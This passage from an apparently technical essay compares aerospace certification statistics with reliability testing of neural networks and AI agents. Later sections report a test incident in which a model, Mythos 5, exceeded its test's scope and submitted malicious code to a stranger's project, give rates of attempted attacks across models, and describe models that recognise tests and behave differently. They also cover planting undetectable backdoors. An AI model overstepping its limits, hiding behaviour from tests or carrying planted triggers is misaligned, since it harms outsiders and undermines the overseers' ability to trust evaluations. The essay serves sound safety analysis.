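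OceanGate relied partly on sensors that measured strain in Titan's hull and detected sounds of cracking. They recorded a loud noise in July 2022, at the end of dive 80. According to NTSB findings quoted by gCaptain, a shipping news site, the company misread the data and did not realise that it should have retired the hull then. An aircraft maker tests a wing that will never fly, so it can learn what damage looks like before passengers are at risk. OceanGate was monitoring the same hull that carried its passengers, and each dive used up some of that hull's life.

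### Exposure without wear

A frozen network does not wear out, so if conditions stay the same, its millionth input is no more likely to cause a failure than its first. But the chance that it has failed at least once grows with use. A network that fails on average once in a million independent inputs has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in its first million.

A network has the same chance of failing in every hour, which corresponds to a Weibull shape parameter of 1. It therefore needs a longer test than a part that wears out, which becomes more likely to fail as the test goes on. Showing a 90 percent chance of completing a service life without a failure, with 95 percent confidence, takes 28.4 failure-free service lives for a network, compared with about two for a metal wing.

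Developers can often run a network much faster than real time, which makes up for some of this, but they have no equivalent of the load enhancement factor. Testing in dense fog would produce more failures per hour, but nobody has measured an exponent that converts hours in fog into hours of ordinary service. The failures in fog might also have different causes from those in ordinary service.

### Long tasks for AI agents

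AI agents compare more directly with fatigue life, because they carry out tasks in many steps and a mistake at any step can ruin the whole task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50 percent horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Users often need much higher reliability. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate it. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate halves with every additional 50 percent horizon:

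success rate = 0.5^(t/T₅₀).

The horizon for a success rate p is then T₅₀ · ln p / ln 0.5. The 99 percent horizon is 1/69 of the 50 percent horizon, so an agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about seven minutes.

METR's early data fitted this model fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25 compared with the predicted 0.32. Ord suggested that tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies about 6 percent at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20 percent.

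Hamilton then fitted Weibull curves to METR's data in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents* (2026). Every model had a shape parameter below 1, which means that its failure rate falls as a task goes on. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew the assumption of a constant rate. Most agents had a shape parameter of about 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people.

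The change greatly shortens the estimated length of tasks an agent can do reliably. With a shape parameter of 0.6, the agent with an eight-hour horizon reaches a 99 percent success rate only on tasks of about 25 seconds. Ord points out that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long. He concludes that these horizons are deeply uncertain.

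### Mixed tasks can hide the failure rate

The failure rate can also appear to fall when it is constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. The agent succeeds on 75 percent of 10-minute tasks. A single constant rate would then predict 5 percent success at 100 minutes, but the true figure is 47 percent, almost all of it from easy tasks. The failure rate seems to fall because only the easy tasks still have a good chance of success at that length. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

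Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no curve of this kind, however accurate, can rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Running each task more than once provides the missing information. If the rate is constant within each task, the chance of succeeding twice at a 50-minute task equals the chance of succeeding once at a 100-minute task. This holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. If the rate rises during a task, the longer task with the equal chance is less than twice as long, and if the rate falls, it is more than twice as long.

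Zhao applied this to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling rate. For the leading models in METR's newer data, the matching task was typically only about 1.4 times as long, which suggests a rising rate. In the older data, all five leading models showed a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs started at different times to avoid faults shared within a batch. But when Zhao limited the analysis of the newer data to tasks that people had timed, none of the ten leading models differed clearly from a constant rate.

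The evidence for a rising rate could mean that mistakes build up as an agent works, or that long tasks are harder for agents than the time humans need for them suggests. Distinguishing the two would require testing the same task at several lengths, and METR's data include no such tests. Zhao's method also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that METR's usual curve describes the results correctly.

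The 99 percent horizon could in principle be measured without settling any of this. By the zero-failure rule, a model would have to complete 299 independent tasks of one length without a failure. METR's newer collection, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks of all lengths, and METR (2026) says that the latest models fail relatively few of them. In a March note, METR (2026) adds that its results increasingly depend on how analysts model the data. Correcting one mistake lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. The 99 percent horizon is much further from most of the data and is even less certain.

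### Forecasting rare outputs

A language model may answer billions of queries after a test on a few thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to forecast harmful outputs too rare to appear in such a test. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses today may get a harmful answer on another attempt. The paper measures the probability of a harmful answer to each query, which provides information even when every observed answer is harmless.

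The forecast depends on the most dangerous queries. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample, predicts that in many cases these follow a simple pattern. The method has three steps:

1. Measure the probability p of the harmful output for each test query and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
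3. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as one query in 100,000.

Suppose that the most dangerous query in 100 produces a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4. In a straight-line extrapolation, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The most dangerous query in 100,000 would therefore produce a harmful answer with a probability of about 1.7 percent. If the second measured probability had been 2.5 times lower, this forecast would have been about four times lower.

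Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on questions about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

- **Typical error:** 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts were very far off.
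- **Direction:** 34 percent of forecasts were too low. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was too low 72 percent of the time.
- **Larger deployments:** from 1,000 queries, the team forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in up to 500,000. The average error was a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. A smaller, more realistic test sampled full answers and searched them for key information. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would produce that information more than half the time.

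These results are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but a tenfold error is too large for a design value. The forecasts also have no stated confidence. A developer could add a safety factor based on past errors, but the largest errors would make that factor very large.

### What supports each extrapolation

The load enhancement factor and the forecasts of rare outputs both depend on a fitted relationship holding beyond the tested range. For composites, engineers can check the physical reason for the relationship by scanning a wing during the test, cutting it open afterwards and comparing the damage with that in specimens tested at lower loads. If the wing failed in a different way, the factor does not apply.

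Jones and colleagues have no such mechanism to inspect. Their extrapolation holds only if the most dangerous queries in a large deployment resemble those in the small test, apart from being more extreme. A new way of phrasing a request could break the pattern without any sign in the earlier data. They did not test any change in the kinds of queries, and they note that attackers may adapt.

One advantage of the forecasts is that the team could compare them with the true results. Aircraft makers can seldom afford to run a second wing for 13.6 lives to check a test at higher load. But the comparisons cover at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues' view that this takes only slightly more extrapolation is too optimistic, because the pattern would have to hold for three more tenfold increases that nobody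 has checked, even though the distance looks short on a logarithmic graph.

The mechanism proposed for agents is a chain of steps, each with the same chance of failure. If this model were correct, it would justify extrapolating to 99 percent reliability, but METR's data cannot establish that it is. Developers should therefore claim 99 percent reliability only for the kinds and lengths of task on which tests have shown it directly.

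Jones and colleagues suggest repeating their forecasts during deployment, using the queries the model receives. Each forecast would then extrapolate less far, and repeating them could reveal a change in the queries. Titan also had monitoring, but its operator misjudged the warning. A developer who relies on repeated forecasts would need to decide beforehand what result would require withdrawing the model from service.

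## Redundant parts and correlated failures

A developer who cannot show that one network is reliable enough may add a second network, or a monitor that checks the first. In structural engineering, clause (b) requires only 90 percent content for redundant structure, instead of 99 percent. Whether a similar reduction is justified for networks depends on how often the second component works when the first one fails.

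### Why a second member earns relief

Suppose each of two members has a 10 percent chance of being weaker than its design value. If their strengths are independent, both are weaker in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of pairs, which is the fraction that clause (b) allows for a single member. The fraction is higher for members from the same batch. If their strengths are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, both fall below the design value in about 2.2 percent of pairs.

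The structure has two further protections. Engineers size each member for the load it would carry after its neighbour broke, so in normal use it carries much less than it could. A broken member also stays broken, so inspectors have a chance to find it before the next one fails.

When two networks share a camera, fog that hides the runway hides it from both. An engineer can give a panel a measured reserve of strength by making it thicker, but nobody knows how to give the second network a measured reserve against fog. A wrong output also leaves no damage to inspect. A difference between the two outputs shows that something is wrong but not which network to trust.

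### How often two networks fail together

If each network fails with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their records of passes and failures, then

Pr(both fail) = p² + ρ·p(1 − p).

If two networks each fail on 1 percent of inputs and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 percent of inputs. If the correlation between their failures is ρ = 0.3, the joint failure rate is 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099, or about 0.31 percent, which is about 31 times as high.

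| Each network fails on | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.31% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.03% |

When each network's failure rate p is small, the rate at which both fail together is close to ρ·p, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. At ρ = 0.3, adding a second network therefore cuts failures by a factor of about three, even if p is made smaller still.

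For very reliable systems, even a tiny correlation between failures matters. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 inputs would fail together once in 10 billion if they were independent. A correlation of 0.0001 would make joint failures eleven times as common, and no practical test could rule out a correlation that small. Butler and Finelli therefore argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such levels of reliability.

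### Programs written separately

Software engineers once hoped that if several teams wrote the same program, the versions would fail independently and a majority vote of their outputs could correct individual errors. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two US universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. It then ran on a million more, and the researchers compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

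Of the 27 versions, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions failed independently. One version failed on 323 tests, and a version from the other university failed on all 323 of them, though it failed on fewer than one test in a thousand overall.

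Some of these programs contained the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small program and might not extend to others. Supporters of the voting method disputed the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

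A rerun with AI coding agents gave a similar result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 23 models working in three programming languages. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the entry test. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Many of the programs made the same geometric error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

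Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and voting easily removes a fault that only one of the three programs has, but not one that two of them share. The 95th percentile was 429 failures for single programs and 419 for groups of three.

### Shared errors among current models

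Networks trained on similar data also make similar mistakes. Most measurements of this come from language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

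*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the same pattern in newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The formula for coupons from one batch gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), so the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

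Part of that correlation may come from errors in the test labels. When a label is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the models appear to fail together. For models that score 92 percent, errors in 2 percent of the labels would produce a correlation of about 0.2 even if the models' real mistakes were independent. That would not explain all of the 0.56, but it is a reason to check the labels before relying on any such figure.

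Other studies report correlations in a similar range. *Hidden Clones* (2026) measured 0.53 between families and 0.67 within a family for models that answer questions about images. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters. None of these studies tested runway detectors, so a developer would have to measure the correlation for the actual pair of networks. If it were 0.56, two networks that each fail on 1 percent of inputs would fail together on 0.56 percent, and the second would catch fewer than half of the first one's failures.

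Voting among such models has had mixed results. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), panels of different models beat repeated answers from single models by 12 to 17 percentage points on one mathematics test. The advantage nearly vanished on two other tests, where the panels consisted of equally strong models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent.

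A low correlation is not enough either. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, so by the same kind of calculation they would be wrong in more than 40 percent of the cases a leading model got wrong.

### Checking a network against geometry

A different kind of redundancy checks the output against facts that the network did not learn. Valentin and colleagues built such a monitor for their runway detector, adapting a method that aircraft use to find faulty satellite signals. It works in four steps:

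1. The network locates the four runway corners in the image and estimates the uncertainty of each location.
2. A solver finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners, using the real corners' known coordinates.
3. The program calculates where the real corners would appear in the image from that position.
4. It compares these points with the network's corners, scales each mismatch by the estimated uncertainty, and adds up the squares. If the total is too large, it rejects the output.

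Four corners give eight coordinates, and the solver uses them to find six unknowns, which leaves two for checking. If the errors follow the normal distributions that the network predicts, the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by its predicted variance, exceeds x with probability e^(−x/2). A threshold of 13.8 would reject one good output in 1,000.

To test the monitor, the team shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres in the network's outputs on the validation images. The totals for these false outputs were clearly separate from the normal ones, because no aircraft position fits a runway of the wrong length. The monitor cannot catch an error that moves all the corners consistently. For example, if the network outlined a parallel runway of the same size, the corners would perfectly fit a position off to one side. The monitor also depends on the network's own uncertainty estimates,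 so it can miss a real fault if these are too large.

Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate how large an undetected error could be. For each direction of error, their bound is

protection level = g·λ + k·σ.

Here λ is the largest mismatch that the monitor is likely to miss, g is how far the worst fault moves the position estimate per unit of mismatch, and k·σ is an allowance for ordinary noise. If the bound exceeds the limit for safe flight, the aircraft switches to other instruments.

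With four corners and six unknowns, the bound covers faults in only one corner at a time. A misplaced far end moves two corners, so the error that the 2025 monitor caught in simulation lies outside the 2026 guarantee. Adding more runway markings or taking the orientation from other instruments would extend the coverage. The second option would leave three unknowns and allow for faults in two corners.

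Bruvik and colleagues also assume that corners fail independently, and acknowledge that they have no measured fault rates. If each corner failed 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more would fail in 0.06 percent of images. With a correlation of 0.3 between corners, the figure would be at least 0.31 percent. Glare or a misread runway end could easily affect several corners at once, so the independence assumption needs testing before anyone relies on the bound.

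Monitors can also check the flight conditions with other sensors, compare the image with the training data, or look for unusual values inside the network. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging all monitors by the share of dangerous images they reject and the share of safe images they mistakenly reject. The second share matters because failures are rare. If a network fails on 1 percent of images, a monitor that catches 95 percent of the failures and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the good outputs raises about five false alarms for every real one.

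### Whether the monitor makes the network unnecessary

For runway detection, a monitor good enough to trust does not make the network unnecessary, because checking an answer is easier than finding one. The geometric test can reject a wrong set of corners but cannot find the right ones in an image. Dario and colleagues note that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks.

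The monitor needs a fallback. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, where two different programs control the wing's slats and flaps. If their outputs differ too much, the system disconnects, and the crew can land safely using backup procedures. An aircraft with a camera-based landing system could switch to satellite or radio guidance, or abandon the approach. If the other guidance were always available and equally precise, the network would add little. The network is most useful at airports without such guidance, where a rejected output would usually mean abandoning the approach.

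The objection is stronger for collision avoidance, where a table already holds the right advice. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes networks that reproduce 99.65 percent of the advice in a simplified horizontal system and 97.77 percent in a vertical one. A smaller table, the safety net, stores the correct advice for the remaining cases. Together they give the right advice at every grid point of the original table, though the system has to round inputs that fall between them. The paper's reason for keeping the networks is that they save memory. The two systems take up 4.8 and 223 mebibytes (MiB), while a full table takes up at least 4,096 MiB, which is too large for current aircraft computers.

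That comparison is misleading because the full table is for a much larger system than the simplified ones. The simplified grids have about 2.2 million and 36.5 million points, so tables storing one byte of advice per point would take about 2 and 35 MiB, less than the networks and safety nets together. More compact storage could shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, according to the paper, but the horizontal system's networks alone are larger than its plain table. Networks may still save memory in a full-scale system, which has far more grid points, but this demonstration does not show that they do.

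### Which architectures earn a lower content

Clause (b) lets the weak fraction rise from 1 to 10 percent. The equivalent for a network would be letting it fail ten times as often, which is reasonable only if the second component prevents at least nine in ten of those failures. To meet that condition, two networks that each fail on 1 percent of inputs would need an error correlation below about 0.09, far lower than the studies above found between models of similar ability.

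A monitor could meet this requirement, and the developer can use the B-basis calculation to test whether it does. If the monitor catches 29 out of 29 independent failures, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 90 percent of such failures. A network that fails on 1 percent of approaches would need about 2,900 independent approaches to produce 29 failures. Artificial faults are quicker to make but cover only the kinds that testers think of, so the 184-metre test is not enough to justify relief for the runway monitor.

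The fallback also has to work in the conditions that make the network fail. Satellite guidance works in fog, but a second camera may not. A camera network with a well-tested monitor and independent guidance could therefore qualify for a lower content. A network with a complete safety net could too, at least for inputs on the grid, where the table corrects every error.

Two networks trained on similar images should not automatically qualify for the looser requirement allowed for redundant parts, but the developer can test the pair as a single component. If at least one network is right on each of 10,000 independent approaches, then the rate at which both are wrong is below 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence, however correlated their errors are. The developer can claim that rate for the whole system only if the system can identify which network is right when they disagree, or can safely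 abandon the approach.

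## Failures that random testing does not find

A test on 10,000 random approaches can allow for correlated failures, but it still relies on the sixth premise, that inputs in service are not chosen to exploit the network's weak spots and that the network behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. This premise fails if someone searches for inputs that make the network fail, if the supplier has planted a hidden flaw, or if the network detects that it is being tested and behaves differently in service.

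### Random samples and targeted search

*Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error* (Roy, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) simulates networks that predict physical quantities, such as the pressure in a heat exchanger. Part of each network runs on an optical device, which calculates by passing light through lenses and masks. Manufacturers cannot build these devices exactly as designed, so each simulated device has 32 settings, including focus and alignment, that can take any value within stated tolerances.

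The team trained 120 models across four tasks, six training methods and five random seeds. For each model, it measured the average prediction error on 1,000 devices with random settings. It then used several search algorithms to look among devices within tolerance for the one with the largest error.

For all 120 models, the search found a worse device than random testing did. Its error was 1.06 to 2.71 times that of the worst of the 1,000 random devices, with a median of 1.63. The search used about 16,000 trials per model, so the team ran the same number of random trials on 24 of the models. The error of the device found by the search was still 1.21 to 2.26 times that of the worst random device. For four models the team tried 100,000 random devices, and none had an error as large as that of the device found by the search.

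None of the first 1,000 random devices reached that error either, so the Clopper–Pearson method puts the chance of drawing such a device at no more than 0.37 percent. That bound is correct, even though the search found such a device.

For 39 heat-exchanger models, the team also calculated the Wilks limit from 59 random devices. Eleven models passed this test with a 1 percent limit on the error in average pressure, and none of their 1,000 random devices exceeded that error, but the search found a device that did. Five other models passed with a 5 percent limit, although up to 0.8 percent of their random devices exceeded it and the searched devices reached errors of 6.4 to 6.9 percent. The Wilks limit worked as intended there, because it allows up to 5 percent of devices to exceed it.

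### Why rare failures can be easy to find

Like a tolerance bound on strength, a bound from random testing limits how common bad devices are, but not how bad they are. It also does not limit how easily someone can find one. In six models that the team examined closely, the device found by the search had all eight of its blur and contrast settings at one end of their ranges. The chance that a random device has all eight settings within the tenth of the range nearest that end is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. A search can find such a device because it can calculate how the error changes with each setting and adjust all 32 settings together. For models trained on devices with varied settings, 30 such steps were enough on three of the four tasks to reach, on average, at least 97 percent of the highest error found.

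A simple model gives a rough size for the gap. Suppose that the error is the sum of D separate effects, each varying uniformly between −a and a around its average. The worst case lies D·a above the average. The sum has a standard deviation of a√(D/3), and the largest of N random results is typically about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. The worst case is therefore further from the average than the worst random result by a factor of

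D·a / [ a√(D/3) · √(2 ln N) ] = √( 3D / (2 ln N) ).

With 32 settings, this factor is 3.0 for 200 random devices, 2.6 for 1,000 and 1.9 for a million, so more sampling helps very little. The formula is only a guide, since Roy and colleagues measured factors of 2.0 to 5.4 at 1,000 devices for most of their models. For an image made of 150,528 numbers, the formula gives a factor of about 157 even after 10,000 random trials. Real networks do not simply add up separate effects, but the calculation helps explain why a deliberately chosen change can make a network fail when random changes of the same size hardly matter.

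The six worst devices had the least blur and almost perfect alignment, and they may have been the worst because the networks had adapted to imperfect devices during training. An engineer would not have picked them as the worst, and testing only the most degraded device would have missed them.

These results all come from simulation, with tolerances the team chose as representative. Nobody knows the true worst case. The team calculated a guaranteed upper limit on the error for two models, but at full tolerances it was more than 600 million times as large as the highest error found.

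The worst case matters if something in service searches for it. Suppose a network fails on one image in a million. This would hardly affect ordinary flights, and no realistic test set would reveal it. But someone who ran a copy of the network on 1,000 random images a second would find a failing image in about 17 minutes on average, and could then use that image repeatedly.

A search can find such failures without malicious intent. The Airbus network described earlier sometimes rated parts of a fuselage as safer than they were. If a design program used such a network to look for the lightest acceptable part, it would tend to select parts that the network overrated, because they can be light and still appear strong enough.

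### Planted behaviour

A company that trains a network for a customer can also build in a failure deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate program but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits.

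The paper has two main results:

- **Testing from outside.** The first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of the key can produce. The altered classifier gives its normal answer unless the input carries a valid signature. Finding even one input on which it differs from the original would require an infeasible amount of computing, and seeing some signed inputs does not help anyone make new ones.
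- **Inspection from inside.** The second result holds even if the customer has the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training method but secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers that the method starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of network, both based on random features.

Suppose a random input had one chance in 2¹²⁸ of carrying a valid signature. A tester who tried a billion random inputs a second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in a trillion of finding an input with a valid signature.

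Both results assume a dishonest trainer, and neither is evidence that ordinary training produces such triggers by accident. They also depend on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain problems, such as forging a signature, are too hard to solve in practice.

A tolerance bound for the altered network remains correct for natural inputs, because they almost never contain the trigger, but it doesn't apply to inputs made by someone with the key. Materials testing has no equivalent problem. A dishonest supplier could ship weak laminate or falsify the test certificates, but could not make a laminate that passes every strength test and then breaks on a signal.

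Later work has narrowed the problem. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only mislabel training examples. If a network can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof. Attacker and defender both succeeded when the rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

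This helps much more after an attack than before approval, because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not supply them. The proof also does not cover attackers who tamper with the random numbers, as in the 2022 paper, or who write the trigger directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024.

### Models that recognise tests

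Language models can violate the sixth premise without an attacker, because they can often tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for it with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal values. In all six models studied, the best probe scored a random test prompt above a random real one more than 70 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. This shows that the models' internal values contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that this information changes the models' behavior.

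*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures both how reliably a model recognises tests and how recognisable each test is. The second measurement can help an authority choose between tests.

A security incident in July 2026 shows why recognition matters. The UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test had internet access and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project.

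*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such behaviour is by running eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, several times each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
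| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Opus 5.5's 300 runs without an attack cover only 100 scenarios, three times each. They meet the A-basis standard only if each run is counted separately, which gives an upper bound of 1 percent on the attack rate. Counting each scenario once raises the bound to 3 percent.

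The models' ability to recognize tests is a bigger problem than the repeated scenarios. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) in its written reasoning in only 2 percent of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45 percent of the time. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, showed much higher awareness of being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models behave better or only notice tests more often.

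GPT-5.5's zero is also hard to interpret, because when it did not complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. It might attack where the obstacles are smaller.

Suppose a model misbehaves on 10 percent of the tasks it classifies as real work and on none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 97 percent of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.1 × 0.03, or 0.3 percent. If it misclassifies only 1 percent of real tasks as tests, the rate in service is 9.9 percent, 33 times as high. Running more tests would only make the estimate of 0.3 percent more precise, because the test results and the service results come from different populations. The model's response to the test creates that difference.

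Test results can also be too pessimistic. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, so it might attack less when it takes the targets to be real. However, models also mistake real use for simulation. During the July incident, Mythos 5 treated a real person as part of the simulation, and OpenAI found reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated. Good behaviour deserves much less weight if the model has recognised that it is being tested.

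Questioning the model does not solve the problem. The researchers replayed the incident with 16 added statements indicating that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When they asked Mythos 5 separately, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs. It still continued in three of 25 runs after they added an explicit instruction not to attack.

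### Why a runway detector is less exposed

If a runway detector's test images are taken on ordinary flights with the camera it uses in service, they contain nothing that marks them as a test. Training rewards the detector only for locating the runway's corners accurately, so it has no wider goal that it could advance by behaving differently in tests.

A vision network may do better or worse on simulated images than on real ones because the two look different. This is an ordinary mismatch between the test sample and service, and testers can correct it by using real images. They have no equally simple correction for a language model, which can pick up clues that it is being tested from the wording of a task, the computer it works on or the responses of its tools. UK AISI has built a more realistic test setting, which simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Greater realism should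 help, but testers would still have to measure how often each new model recognizes the test.

### Restricting inputs and suppliers

The most reliable protection against deliberate searches for failures is to limit who can choose the inputs. To exploit an image on which the network fails, an attacker would have to alter the runway, its surroundings or the camera, and the alteration would have to work as the view changes during the approach. Airports already control access to runways. A public chatbot lacks this protection because any user can try as many prompts as the service allows. When a design program exploits errors in a fuselage network, engineers can recalculate the chosen design with the slower method that the network replaced.

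To guard against hidden triggers, the customer needs some control over the supplier. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could provide the random numbers and demand a proof that the trainer did the agreed calculation. Such proofs take much more work than the training itself, and they do not protect against a supplier hired to design the training method. A little extra training by the customer may not help, because signature-based triggers can survive it. Adding random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, can disable a trigger only if the customer knows how large a change the trigger needs.

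A developer could also train the whole network in-house, but this can reduce accuracy. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, trained two versions of a runway detector. One started from a general-purpose image network trained on 142 million pictures, and its median error on test images was 1.9 pixels. The other started from scratch, and its median error was 3.2 pixels despite training for twice as long.

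### Searching as well as sampling

Roy and colleagues recommend using random tests to estimate how often errors exceed a limit, and a search to find out how large the errors can get. For a runway detector, the search could cover sun angle, haze, camera position and other realistic conditions. An authority would then receive a bound on the failure rate, a list of the worst cases found, and a statement of how much searching was done to find them.

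A search that finds no failures does not provide a confidence level, because it may have found nothing either because the network is sound or because the method was poor. In the optical study, random combinations of extreme settings found errors within 10 percent of those found by the best search on eight of 24 models. On four heat-exchanger models, the full search found errors 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those found by random combinations. The search should therefore use several methods and be at least as thorough as anything the network will face in service. Even then, it would not find a trigger protected by a digital signature.

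Developers can also train on the cases that a search finds. When the final stage of training mixed devices found by search with random ones, the worst error found was 13 to 44 percent lower on average, depending on the task, than when training continued on random devices alone. The improvement held against search methods that the team had not used in training.

### Evidence from inside the network

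Engineers learn about a composite part by cutting it open after a test, and researchers can now do something similar with a network. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues wanted to know whether their runway detector relied on the runway itself or on accidental features of the training images. Their analysis had four steps:

1. The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The team broke these descriptions down into combinations of 512 basic patterns, with at most eight patterns per patch.
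2. The images came from four sources, one flight simulator and three collections of satellite or aerial pictures. The team measured how often each pattern appeared in each source.
3. It labelled the half of the patterns with the steadiest rates "content" and the other half "style". The content patterns it displayed responded to runway edges, painted markings and the horizon, and the style patterns to textures and rendering faults.
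4. It calculated how much the network's final step depends on each pattern. Content patterns accounted for 82 percent of the total.

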